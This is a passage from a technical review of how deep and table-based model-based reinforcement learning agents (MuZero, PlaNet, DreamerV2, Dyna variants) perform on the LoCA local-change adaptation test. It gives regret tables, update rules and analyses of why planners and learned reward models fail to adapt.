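Evaluation episodes start outside the T1-zone, in the area where the best destination changes between the tasks. Wan and colleagues trained PlaNet for 300,000 steps in Phase 1 and 250,000 in Phase 2, and DreamerV2 for 1 million and 500,000. In their later experiments, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept Phase 1 the same length but doubled Phase 2 for PlaNet and tripled it for DreamerV2, which gave the agents more time to adapt.

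Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also made a harder version in which the targets move to new positions on a circle in every episode, always opposite each other. They gave T2 a different colour so the agent could tell the targets apart. When the targets are fixed, an agent can learn that one corner of the image is worth less than before, but when they move, it has to connect the lower reward with the target itself, wherever it appears.

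## What MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 scored

In 2020, MuZero adapted faster than a model-free agent on the Mountain Car version of the LoCA test, but it needed new experience from outside the T1-zone, which an ideal planner would not need. In 2022, PlaNet and DreamerV2 learned task A on Reacher and then failed to adapt in Phase 2. The two experiments used different environments and different scores, so we can't tell from them which of the three agents adapts best.

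### How the Mountain Car experiment worked

Van Seijen and colleagues chose MuZero because they considered it the most impressive deep model-based agent of the time, given its results on Atari games. They ran an implementation by Anurag Koul and kept most of the settings from the original MuZero paper. The networks were small, with a hidden state of eight numbers, because the agent observed only the car's position and velocity.

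MuZero ran 50 search simulations before each move. The researchers also tried 100, which made little difference, so a slightly larger search would probably not have improved its score much. They varied two other settings:

- The unroll length K is the number of steps the model predicts ahead during training. They reported results for 3 and 5.
- The root exploration noise controls how widely the search explores at the first move of each simulated future. With little noise, it concentrates on the actions that the policy network already favours. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9.

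The model-free baseline was Sarsa(λ) with λ = 0.9. It estimated values with tile coding, a common choice for Mountain Car, rather than with a neural network. Ten overlapping grids of 10 by 10 tiles covered the range of positions and velocities, and each estimate was the sum of one learned number from each grid.

Both agents trained for 200,000 steps in Phase 1, 5,000 in Phase 2 and 40,000 in Phase 3. To keep the car inside the T1-zone, the researchers replaced every action beyond position 0.4 with a push to the right, so the car always reached the hilltop within a few steps. MuZero had trouble finding T2 at the bottom of the valley, so when training covered the whole environment, the researchers started half of the episodes in a smaller region around T2. They did the same for Sarsa(λ).

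The researchers also measured each agent's regret on task B without the usual Phases 1 and 2. Untrained agents' initial values might have given one of them an advantage, so the researchers first trained both on a version of task A with scrambled controls. The action that normally pushes the car left did nothing, the one that normally does nothing pushed it right, and the one that normally pushes it right pushed it left. This gave the agents comparable starting points without teaching them dynamics they could reuse.

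### MuZero's regret

The table gives both regrets in thousands of steps. The figures after ± appear to be standard errors.

| Agent | K | Noise | LoCA regret | Regret after scrambled training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarsa(λ) | – | – | 7.30 ± 1.05 | 12.55 ± 1.84 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.1 | 5.93 ± 0.58 | 20.86 ± 0.85 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.2 | 2.24 ± 0.41 | 15.21 ± 1.23 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.4 | 4.35 ± 0.19 | 19.42 ± 0.96 |
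| MuZero | 5 | 0.1 | 6.12 ± 0.85 | 14.45 ± 0.24 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.2 | 2.46 ± 0.38 | 12.16 ± 0.84 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.4 | 4.66 ± 0.31 | 13.57 ± 0.78 |

MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps, where the ideal is 0. That is less than a third of the 7,300 steps for Sarsa(λ), the model-free baseline. These regrets correspond to MuZero reaching T2 in time in about 94% of evaluation episodes, averaged over the 40,000 steps of Phase 3, and Sarsa(λ) in about 82%.

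A car starting midway between the end points needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach either one, so MuZero's regret of 2,240 steps is equivalent to failing every evaluation over about 19 to 28 such trips' worth of experience. For Sarsa(λ), the equivalent is about 61 to 91 trips.

MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) depends on the noise setting. At 0.2, the lead is much larger than the margins of error. At 0.1, MuZero's regret of about 6,000 steps is too close to Sarsa(λ)'s to establish a difference. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer converged to the correct policy. Comparing MuZero's best setting with Sarsa(λ) also favors MuZero, because the researchers identified that setting by its LoCA regret and reported only one setting for Sarsa(λ).

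The last column suggests that MuZero's lead isn't simply due to learning Mountain Car faster. After scrambled training, MuZero's regret at its best LoCA setting was 15,210 steps, compared with 12,550 for Sarsa(λ). With training on Phases 1 and 2 instead, regret was about 85% lower for MuZero and about 42% lower for Sarsa(λ). MuZero therefore carried over more that was useful for task B. This may have been knowledge of the dynamics that it used for planning, network features that helped it learn faster in Phase 3, or both, but regret alone can't distinguish between them.

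Raising MuZero's unroll length K from 3 to 5 lowered its regret after scrambled training by 3,000 to 6,500 steps, depending on the noise, but its LoCA regret stayed about the same or rose slightly. If the researchers had chosen K by how quickly MuZero learned task B without useful preparation, they would have picked 5, which would not have improved adaptation.

### How much weight the MuZero result can bear

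Phase 2 lasted only 5,000 steps, one-fortieth as long as Phase 1, though MuZero still visited T1 hundreds of times. Later LoCA experiments on Mountain Car gave other agents at least 1.5 million steps in Phase 2. Part of MuZero's regret could therefore come from its model not having fully learned the new reward. A longer Phase 2 might have lowered the regret, or raised it if MuZero had begun to forget the rest of the environment.

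The experiment also covers only one implementation with small networks on one task. Van Seijen and colleagues used 10 runs for the grid world but don't state how many they averaged for the Mountain Car scores. The regrets in the two environments aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in length and difficulty.

Wan and colleagues relied on MuZero's earlier score instead of rerunning it, so MuZero has no result under the 2022 rules. The earlier score shows that MuZero fell short of the ideal in that experiment, but not what return it would have reached by the end of a long Phase 2. The researchers suggest that the way MuZero updates its value function is part of the problem.

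Van Seijen and colleagues also tried to score PlaNet. It interested them because it does not rely on a learned value function, which may reflect the agent's old behaviour. PlaNet requires continuous actions, so they built a version of Mountain Car with continuous controls and similar travel times. PlaNet could not solve this version, so they did not report its regret.

They thought PlaNet most likely failed to learn the task because reaching an end point took 80 to 120 steps. PlaNet had previously succeeded on tasks with rare rewards when the goal was much closer, such as the original Reacher, where it was 10 to 15 steps away by their estimate. Since PlaNet ignores rewards beyond the end of the action sequences it samples, a distant goal may not affect which actions it chooses. The result shows a limit on the tasks PlaNet could learn, but not whether it adapts to a local change.

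### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher

Wan and colleagues could test PlaNet properly on Reacher because the targets are close enough for it to learn task A. They tested DreamerV2 there too. In Phase 3, PlaNet trained for 250,000 steps and DreamerV2 for 1 million. They ran each agent five times and averaged the results of five episodes at each evaluation.

The experiments compared two variants of each agent to test whether it could adapt while old experience remained in the replay buffer, and whether removing that experience would help. The first variant kept its buffer throughout, with enough room for everything from all three phases. The second emptied its buffer at the start of each new phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. In Phase 2, those episodes took place inside the T1-zone, like the rest of that phase's training.

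Clearing the buffer gives the agent help that the LoCA setup normally forbids, because someone has to know that the task has changed. But it also leaves the agent with no stored experience from outside the T1-zone during Phase 2, so the agent has to rely on what its networks retain from earlier training.

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each variant. For DreamerV2, they tried 32 combinations of the discount factor, the strength of the incentive for the actor to vary its actions, and the weight of a training term that keeps the model's predicted latent states close to those it infers from images. For PlaNet, they tried 12 combinations of the learning rate and the weight of a similar training term.

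PlaNet also needed a larger search. With the recommended search settings, some runs got stuck on a poor solution in Phase 1, which would have made the test inconclusive. Wan and colleagues lengthened the action sequences to 50 steps and had PlaNet consider 4,000 of them in each of 25 rounds, or 100,000 simulated sequences per plan. T2 was about 25 actions away on average, so it was usually well within PlaNet's planning range. PlaNet's failure on Reacher therefore can't be explained in the same way as its failure to learn Mountain Car.

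Neither agent adapted in Phase 2, whether or not it kept its buffer. Wan and colleagues plot the returns as learning curves and do not list the final values.

With the buffer cleared, both agents had settings that passed 80% of the optimal return in Phases 1 and 3. When the buffer was kept, no setting of either agent passed 80% in Phase 3, an average return of about 1,600 out of a possible 2,000 or so, even though training episodes could again start anywhere. DreamerV2 with the kept buffer continued to favour the worse target even when Phase 3 was extended.

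In Phase 3, the agents that kept their buffers could visit the whole environment again and still did not learn to act well. Their failure in Phase 2 therefore came from a general difficulty adapting to the new reward while the old experience remained in the buffer, not just from a failure to spread new information to unvisited states.

The variant with the cleared buffer gives cleaner evidence about local adaptation. The same agents could learn task B once they had experience of the whole environment, so they failed in Phase 2 because they had to adapt with experience of the T1-zone alone. But this condition was demanding, since clearing the buffer deleted the agents' records of T2, and their models' reward predictions confirm that they forgot it.

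### Later tests of the same agents

Two later papers reproduced the Phase 2 failure. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues reran unmodified PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, with 10 runs instead of five and two to three times as much training in Phase 2. Both agents came close to optimal in Phase 1 but failed to adapt in Phase 2. DreamerV2 also failed on the harder version with moving targets. The extra training makes it unlikely that the agents failed in 2022 only because Phase 2 was too short.

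In 2024, Alver and colleagues reported the same outcome for unmodified PlaNet and Dreamer agents whose buffers could hold all their training experience. They found a similar pattern when they added random noise to the rewards and made the T1-zone slippery. They give the number of runs as 10 in one place and 5 in another, so the precision of their averages is uncertain.

The repeated results support the finding for these agents on Reacher, but they come from closely connected teams. Rahimi-Kalahroudi is an author of all three Reacher papers, and the later two reused many of the earlier settings. A test by an independent group in a different environment could be a stronger check.

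### Do these agents adapt better than model-free agents?

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues conclude that many deep model-based agents do not show "the key feature of model-based behavior". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agents adapt no better than model-free ones. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to put both kinds of agent through the same test, and they have seldom done so:

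| Environment and year | Deep model-based agents | Model-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2020 | MuZero; PlaNet (no score) | Sarsa(λ) |
| Mountain Car, 2022 | Deep Dyna-Q | Sarsa(λ) |
| Reacher, 2022 | PlaNet, DreamerV2 | None |
| Reacher, 2023 | PlaNet, DreamerV2 | None |
| Reacher, 2024 | PlaNet, Dreamer | None |

The only direct comparison of MuZero with a model-free agent, however, favors MuZero. Van Seijen and colleagues write that it "substantially outperforms" Sarsa(λ) in LoCA regret, while remaining "a fair amount away from ideal model-based behavior". Later descriptions of the same result mention only that MuZero fell short. Wan and colleagues say that it could not adapt effectively even on simple tasks, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that it "lacks this core capability". These statements make sense if any regret above 0 counts as a failure, but they don't mean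 that MuZero is equivalent to a model-free agent.

Comparing MuZero with Sarsa(λ) doesn't isolate the effect of having a model, because MuZero learned with neural networks and Sarsa(λ) used tile coding. A model-free agent with neural networks of similar size would have been a closer match. MuZero's model would look more useful if that agent adapted more slowly than Sarsa(λ), and less useful if it adapted faster.

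In the 2022 Mountain Car experiments, Sarsa(λ) learned task A but failed to adapt in Phase 2, as expected of an agent without a model. Deep Dyna-Q also failed the test in Phase 2. These results do not show that the two agents were equally far from passing, because Wan and colleagues ran them in separate experiments with different phase lengths, and returns below the near-optimal level are a poor guide to how much an agent has adapted.

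On Reacher, these studies compared PlaNet and DreamerV2 only with the optimal return and didn't run a model-free agent through the LoCA phases. Such an agent would presumably keep going to T1 in Phase 2 and score about half the optimal return. The Reacher results therefore show that both agents adapt poorly, but not whether they adapt better than a model-free agent would.

Running a model-free agent that learns from images would settle this more directly. The experiment would need the same phase lengths, evaluation starts and number of runs, a comparable search for good settings, and a record of where each agent went during evaluation.

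### DreamerV3 and other newer agents

The results above come from agents introduced between 2018 and 2020. A brief search in October 2026 found no LoCA-style test of DreamerV3 or of TD-MPC2, a newer model-based agent for continuous control. The search did not cover EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero designed to learn from less experience.

The earlier studies, from 2020 and 2022, did not test DreamerV3, although Alver and colleagues cite the DreamerV3 paper when they list the agents those studies found unable to adapt. Alver and colleagues don't specify which version of Dreamer they used in their own experiments. They took their baseline agents from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2, so their results are not good evidence about DreamerV3 either.

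*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the reward between episodes by varying the speed at which simulated robots were supposed to move. A standard Dreamer agent struggled with these changes, while agents that also received or inferred information about the current task adapted better. A new target speed affects the reward throughout the robot's movement, whereas the LoCA setup changes it in only one small region, so this result does not show whether Dreamer can work out the distant consequences of a local change.

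Other researchers have focused on changes in dynamics. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) studies robots that resume learning when their dynamics change, and leaves changes to the reward function for future work.

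## Finding the cause in the planner

An agent can correctly predict the new reward at T1 and still go there, because the prediction doesn't affect its actions until it reaches the values or the search that determine them. This fault is hard to isolate in a deep agent, whose model, values and policy all change together. Wan and colleagues looked for it in the three table-based planners that performed alike on the original task but differently after a local change. Two of them failed for different reasons, one of which probably also applies to MuZero.

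### Three nearly identical planners

Two of the planners learn a one-step model. For every state s and action a, a table holds the expected reward r̂(s, a) and the probability p̂(s′ | s, a) of each next state. When the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in S′, it moves its estimates a fraction α towards what it observed:

r̂(S, A) ← r̂(S, A) + α [R − r̂(S, A)]

p̂(s′ | S, A) ← p̂(s′ | S, A) + α [1(s′ = S′) − p̂(s′ | S, A)]

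Here 1(s′ = S′) equals 1 for the state the agent reached and 0 for all others. With α set to 0.2, the predicted reward for a move that always reaches T1 falls from 4 to just under 2 after five visits and to about 1.03 after 20. Phase 2 lasts 50,000 steps, so slow learning of the reward can't explain a failure.

After each step in the environment, the agent also plans by updating the value of one state:

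V(s) ← maxₐ [r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The random-state planner updates a state s picked at random from the whole grid, while the current-state planner always updates the state the agent is in. A third agent, the two-step planner, also picks states at random, but its model predicts two steps ahead instead of one. Each agent uses its model to look ahead from the current state and takes the action with the highest predicted return. During training, 10% of actions are random instead.

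| Planner | Name in the paper | Model | State it updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-state | mb-1-r | One step | Any | Adaptive |
| Current-state | mb-1-c | One step | The agent's own | Non-adaptive |
| Two-step | mb-2-r | Two steps | Any | Non-adaptive |

### Values that change only where the agent is

The random-state planner makes 50,000 value updates in Phase 2, about 500 for each of the 100 cells. An update just outside the T1-zone uses the lowered values inside it, a later update one cell further out uses that new value, and so on. No two cells are more than 27 moves apart, so these updates are more than enough to spread the effect of the new reward across the whole grid, even though the agent never leaves the zone.

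The current-state planner makes just as many updates, but only inside the T1-zone. Its model of the new reward and of the route to T2 is accurate, but its values outside the zone are still the ones it learned in task A. Wan and colleagues call this their first failure mode.

The update rule suggests why this planner moved back and forth and earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1. Take a row of cells leading to T1, ignore the random moves, and suppose the T1-zone extends three moves from T1:

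| Moves from T1 | Value after Phase 1 | Value after Phase 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 (inside the zone) | 3.76 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 3.43 | 3.43 |

From the cell four moves away, entering the zone is now worth 0.97 × 0.94 ≈ 0.91 and stepping back is worth 0.97 × 3.54 ≈ 3.43, so the agent steps back. From the cell five moves away, the best neighbour is the cell it just left, so it returns. The values are frozen during evaluation, so only a random move can break the cycle.

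Sarsa(λ) avoids this problem because it doesn't look ahead. It stores a value for each action in each state, and its value for entering the zone is still the one it learned in task A, so the agent enters and receives a reward of 1. In this test, an agent that used the new reward in only part of its planning did worse than one that ignored it outside the zone.

The current-state planner can recover quickly once it trains everywhere again. Each time it passes through a cell near the zone, it replaces the old value with 0.97 times that of the best neighbour, so the inflated values shrink until the route to T2 is worth more. This would explain why a planner of the same kind, the agent with one value update per step, scored well in the 2020 experiments by van Seijen and colleagues. Its LoCA regret of 1,720 steps was close to the ideal, whereas the current-state planner fails under the 2022 rules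 because it cannot adapt before it leaves the zone. The random moves that Wan and colleagues added to the grid do not explain the difference, since the random-state planner passed on the same grid.

### A model that assumes the old behaviour

The two-step planner spreads its updates over the whole grid, so it does not share the current-state planner's fault. Its problem lies in what its model predicts. After two moves, it updates its estimates as follows:

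r̂₂(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← r̂₂(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ − r̂₂(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

p̂₂(s″ | Sₜ, Aₜ) ← p̂₂(s″ | Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [1(s″ = Sₜ₊₂) − p̂₂(s″ | Sₜ, Aₜ)]

It then plans with the same kind of value update as before, but two steps at a time:

V(s) ← maxₐ [r̂₂(s, a) + γ² Σ p̂₂(s″ | s, a) V(s″)]

The model predicts the result of two moves but receives only the first as an input. The second is whichever move the agent's policy chose when it gathered the data. The model is therefore policy-conditioned, meaning its predictions hold only if the agent keeps behaving as it did then.

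For example, in a corridor with T2 at the left end and T1 at the right, the agent goes right from nearly every cell by the end of Phase 1. It occasionally explores by moving left, say from cell 10 to cell 9, but its next move takes it back to cell 10. After enough such detours, the model predicts that going left from cell 10 leads to cell 10. Two moves left would actually lead to cell 8, and further moves left would lead to T2. The model makes the same error at cell 9, cell 8 and so on, because the agent rarely moved left twice in a row.

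In Phase 2, the agent doesn't visit these cells, so it can't correct the predictions. Planning can spread the lower value of T1 through the whole corridor, but it can't find the route to T2, because going left appears to lead nowhere.

In the noisy grid that Wan and colleagues used, the model still includes the route to T2, but only as a sequence of unlikely moves. If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, an agent that normally heads right but has just moved left will next move right about 76% of the time and left again about 8% of the time.

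A plausible reason this agent moves back and forth is that its updates lowered the value of going to T1 without giving it a usable route to T2, but the researchers don't trace its movements cell by cell.

Van Seijen and colleagues had measured the cost of such models in 2020:

| Steps the model predicts ahead | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 24.87 |
| 5 | 34.77 |

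Extending the model's predictions from one step to two raised the regret about fifteenfold, to well above that of the model-free Sarsa(0.95). Yet when the agents learned a single task from scratch, longer predictions lowered their regret, because one update with a five-step model carries a value across five cells and so speeds up learning. Assuming that the agent will follow its current policy does little harm while the task stays fixed and that policy keeps improving. Choosing the model by its performance on one task would have selected the one that adapted worst.

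Predicting far ahead is a problem only when the model leaves out some of the actions along the way. PlaNet's model predicts 50 steps ahead on Reacher, but it receives every action, so the planner can evaluate a sequence of 50 moves that the agent has never made in that order. Wan and colleagues give LS-Sarsa(λ) as another example of a method whose model leaves actions out. The successor representation also depends on the agent's current policy, because it predicts which states the agent will visit under that policy.

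### MuZero's stored targets

MuZero's dynamics function also receives every action, so its design avoids the two-step planner's fault. Wan and colleagues instead connect its poor adaptation to the way it trains its value network, which works as follows:

1. Before each move, MuZero runs a search from the current state. The search produces a policy and an estimate ν of the state's value.
2. MuZero stores both in its replay buffer, along with the observation, the action and the reward.
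3. During training, it draws a stored sequence and computes a value target for a state in it:

   zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

   where each u is a reward the agent received. In Atari games, n is 10.
4. It adjusts the value network so that its estimate for that state moves closer to zₜ.

The last term of the target stands in for all the rewards after the first n, a shortcut known as bootstrapping. MuZero takes this term from the buffer, which stores the number its search computed when the agent was last in that state.

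Suppose MuZero recorded a trip to T1 in Phase 1 of the Mountain Car test, where γ is 0.99, and samples the state 40 steps before the end. The next 10 rewards are all 0, and the stored value 30 steps from the end is 4 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ 2.99, so the target is 0.99¹⁰ × 2.99 ≈ 2.70. In task B, continuing to T1 from this state is worth only about 0.68. But the agent doesn't return there in Phase 2, so the stored value never changes, and MuZero trains the network towards 2.70 each time it samples this record.

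MuZero repeatedly updates distant values, but always towards old numbers, whereas the current-state planner does not update them. The result is the same, and Wan and colleagues describe it as a variation of their first failure mode.

The search can't make up for the old values unless it reaches an end point. With 50 simulations, each adding one node to the tree, it can look at most 50 moves ahead, and usually far fewer because the simulations are split among alternative moves. A car that starts midway between the end points is at least about 80 moves from either one, so the search compares only old values, even if the model's reward prediction at T1 is perfect. This fits van Seijen and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

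The argument is based on MuZero's published design. Wan and colleagues write only that this fault is "in part responsible" for the result, and they did not test the claim by removing the stored values and rerunning MuZero. Outdated reward predictions are a competing explanation, since Phase 2 was so short that MuZero may have trained its reward model mostly on records from task A. Checking the predicted reward at T1 at the end of Phase 2 could separate the two explanations. If that prediction were close to 1 and the values outside the zone were still high, the fault would be in the planner.

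### Would recomputing the targets help?

MuZero Reanalyze, the sample-efficient version of MuZero, recomputes many of these numbers by going back to stored states and running the search again with its latest networks. Schrittwieser and colleagues use the resulting policy as the training target in 80% of updates. For the value target, they replace the stored νₜ₊ₙ with an estimate from a recent copy of the value network and shorten n from 10 steps to 5.

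Reanalyze removes the fault that Wan and colleagues describe. When the network's values near T1 fall, the targets for states five steps further back fall too, and the change can spread outwards along old trips even if the agent never leaves the T1-zone. But Reanalyze still uses the recorded rewards and actions, and both could cause trouble after a local change.

The recorded rewards affect the training targets close to T1. A Phase 1 trip ends with a reward of 4, which enters the target for each of the last five states. Phase 2 trips give the same states targets based on a reward of 1, so the network trains on contradictory targets until the Phase 1 trips leave the buffer.

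The recorded actions matter more for states further away. Suppose a state is 40 steps from each end point and every stored trip through it went to T1. Even if all the old rewards were corrected, the state's target would fall only to about 0.68, the value of going to T1 in task B. Going to T2 would be worth about 1.35, but no stored trip from that state goes there. The recomputed target therefore gives the value of repeating the old route, which is a mild form of the policy-conditioned fault.

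Fresh searches could partly offset this, because a search from a state close to T2 can reach the reward of 2 and change the policy there. How far the change spreads would depend on the search depth and the number of trips to T2 in the buffer. Training the value network directly on fresh search values, without the recorded steps, would make the targets less dependent on the old route.

Outside the T1-zone, Phase 2 resembles offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored data and gathers none of its own. Reanalyze can work well in that setting. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) combines it with MuZero to make MuZero Unplugged, which outperformed earlier methods on offline benchmarks for Atari and continuous control. In those benchmarks, however, the reward doesn't change after the data is collected. *Efficient Offline Policy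 Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) also lists limited data coverage among the conditions in which MuZero Unplugged may not work well, and a buffer with few trips to T2 would have limited coverage.

### Can MuZero's model support a new plan?

Recomputing the targets helps only if the search accurately evaluates routes the agent seldom took. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls MuZero's model value-equivalent because it is meant to predict the quantities that matter for planning. *What model does MuZero learn?* tests whether such a model predicts the right returns for different action sequences.

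The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on a predictable version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All of them used Reanalyze. Starting from states the agents normally visited, the researchers ran every possible sequence of actions through the learned model and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The sequences were eight actions long in Cart Pole and four in the other two.

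The model's error tended to be larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. Although MuZero's model receives every action as an input, its accuracy depends on the policy that gathered the data. It can represent a different second action, which the two-step planner's model cannot, but it has had little training in predicting the outcome.

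The researchers also tested the model's use in planning. They replaced the value network in the search with random play inside the model, so outdated values could not affect the result. They then removed the influence of the policy network, so the search treated all actions alike at first. This search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. A search with the true dynamics did much better, so the failures came from errors in the model.

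With the policy network restored, the search worked better, partly because it kept to actions for which the model was accurate. At each node, MuZero selects the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the estimated value, P is the probability the policy network gives the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions at that node, and c is about 1.25. An action with a small P receives little attention until the search has tried the others many times. If the network gives one action a probability of 90% and another 2%, and their estimated values are equal, the search first tries the unlikely action only near the end of its 50 simulations.

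This preference is useful on a fixed task but could slow adaptation. After Phase 1, the policy network favours actions that lead to T1, so the search neglects those that lead to T2. The root exploration noise counteracts this. That may partly explain why MuZero's LoCA regret was lower at a noise setting of 0.2 than at 0.1, though it rose again at 0.4.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that a trained MuZero relies little on its search in Atari games. More simulations improved its scores only slightly, with no further gain beyond about 100, and it played well even when it followed the policy network alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search during training. Like the overtrained rats in the devaluation experiments, such an agent can act well from a stored policy as long as the reward stays the same.

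The tasks in these two studies didn't change during training, so the studies don't show how MuZero would adapt to a change. They do give a reason to doubt that fresh targets alone would make it pass the LoCA test.

### A planner that adapts: linear Dyna

The table-based results suggest that an agent should plan with a one-step model and update values across all the states it knows. Wan and colleagues tested this approach on Mountain Car, where position and velocity vary continuously, so the agent can't keep a separate entry for every state.

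The search for the cause started with linear Dyna, an algorithm Sutton and colleagues published in 2012. It uses tile coding to describe each state as a feature vector, a list of ones and zeros. With five overlapping grids of tiles, the vector for every real state has exactly five ones, one for the tile the state occupies in each grid. A linear model predicts the reward and the average next feature vector for each action. The value of a state is the sum of the learned weights for its five active tiles.

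The original algorithm plans from vectors that contain a single 1. These vectors don't correspond to any position and velocity of the car, and Wan and colleagues doubted that planning from them would give a good policy. One likely problem is that each value update assumes the best action for the vector it starts from. If the algorithm updates the five features of a state separately, it may assume a push to the left for one and a push to the right for another, although the car can do only one.

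The modified version, adaptive linear Dyna, plans from the feature vectors of states the agent has visited, which it keeps in a planning buffer. The researchers tested it with three levels of action noise, in which a random action replaced the agent's choice 0%, 30% or 50% of the time. They ran each phase for 2 million steps and repeated the experiment 10 times. At every noise level, adaptive linear Dyna performed well in Phase 1 and came close to the optimal return in Phase 2. The original linear Dyna and Sarsa(λ) both failed to adapt in Phase 2.

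The original algorithm's failure was surprising because it had learned task A well while planning from the same unrealistic vectors. The researchers found that its values were already inaccurate in Phase 1 and became worse in Phase 2. Linear Dyna also learns directly from experience, as a model-free agent does, and the researchers suggest that this kept its values roughly right everywhere in Phase 1, but only inside the T1-zone in Phase 2. If so, model-free learning had hidden the planner's faults until the task changed.

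The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The original version chooses its updates from a priority queue, whereas the modified version samples at random, so the order of updates changed along with the vectors. Varying the size of the planning buffer gives cleaner evidence because everything else stays the same. The researchers tried buffers of 10,000, 200,000 and 4 million vectors, and the largest, which could hold every state from both phases, worked best. The smallest would fill up with states from the T1-zone after 10,000 steps of Phase 2, and the agent would then update values only inside the zone, like the current-state planner.

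A large planning buffer does no harm here because it contains states but no rewards. After the reward at T1 changes, planning can still start from an old feature vector, and the model supplies the current prediction. MuZero's stored values, in contrast, become wrong as soon as the reward changes.

Adaptive linear Dyna needed a lot of exploration. In the best settings, half of its training actions were random when there was no action noise, and all were random at the two higher noise levels. During evaluation, it took the actions with the highest estimated values. The agent also had to track only two variables, and tile coding limits how much a change in one region can affect predictions elsewhere. The result shows that planning with a learned model can pass the test without a table of states, but it doesn't show that the same planner would work with a neural network. When Wan and colleagues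 built a neural version of Dyna with the same kind of planning buffer, it failed to adapt because its reward model was wrong.

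## Finding the cause in the learned model

Even a sound planner heads for the wrong end point if the model predicts the wrong rewards. To pass the LoCA test, an agent must lower its model's predicted reward at T1 from 4 to 1 and keep the prediction of 2 at T2, which it no longer visits. Deep agents have trouble doing both because they train the whole model on samples from a single replay buffer.

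A large buffer keeps the old rewards of 4 at T1 alongside the new rewards of 1, and the network trains on both. Wan and colleagues call this interference from the old task and list it as their third failure mode. A small buffer soon drops the old rewards, but it also drops everything the agent recorded outside the T1-zone, so the network forgets T2, which is their fourth failure mode. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call the choice between these two problems the interference-forgetting dilemma.

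### How old rewards distort the prediction at T1

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of interference. Suppose the buffer holds k old samples of reaching T1, each with a reward of 4, and m new samples with a reward of 1. A reward model that gives the same prediction p for all of them has a total squared error of k(4 − p)² + m(1 − p)². The error is smallest when

p = (4k + m) / (k + m)

which is the average of the rewards in the buffer. With equal numbers of old and new samples, the model predicts 2.5. The prediction falls below T2's reward of 2 only when m exceeds 2k. Until then, an agent that is equally far from both end points will still choose T1.

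Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues measured the rewards that DreamerV2's learned model predicted on Reacher. With a large buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of Phase 2, although the agent had been receiving a reward of 1 there for 1.5 million steps.

Reacher makes the necessary ratio hard to reach. Every step that the arm spends on a target adds another rewarded sample, so an agent that has learned task A fills its buffer with 4s. Suppose the arm spends the same share of its time on T1 in both phases and the buffer drops nothing. The ratio of old to new samples is then the ratio of the phase lengths, and the formula gives these estimates for the end of Phase 2:

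| Experiment on Reacher | Phase 1 steps | Phase 2 steps | Estimated prediction at T1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PlaNet, 2022 | 300,000 | 250,000 | 2.6 |
| PlaNet, 2023 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 2.1 |
| DreamerV2, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 3.0 |
| DreamerV2, 2023 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 2.2 |
| DreamerV2, moving targets, 2023 | 1,500,000 | 3,500,000 | 1.9 |

With fixed targets, the estimate never falls below 2. Phase 2 would have to last more than 600,000 steps for PlaNet and more than 2 million for DreamerV2. The same count helps explain why agents that kept their buffers also did badly in Phase 3 of the 2022 experiments. If DreamerV2 kept visiting T1 throughout Phase 3, the estimate would still be 2.2 at the end.

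These figures are rough because an agent spends less time at T1 while it is still learning task A, and a network may not settle at the exact average. The estimate for moving targets is slightly below T2's reward, yet DreamerV2 failed there too, so old rewards at T1 may not be the only cause of that failure.

### What a small or cleared buffer loses

Clearing the buffer removes the old rewards at once. When Wan and colleagues did this for DreamerV2, the model's prediction for T1 was correct by the end of Phase 2, but its predictions for the rest of the state space were completely wrong.

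A small FIFO buffer has the same effect even if it is never cleared. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that DreamerV2 with such a buffer predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and had completely forgotten the reward at T2. Even an agent that plans well has no reason to go to T2 if it uses this model.

A FIFO buffer that holds B samples loses its last Phase 1 sample after B steps of Phase 2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues plotted the contents of a 3-million-sample buffer on Mountain Car after a 3-million-step Phase 2, and almost every sample came from the T1-zone.

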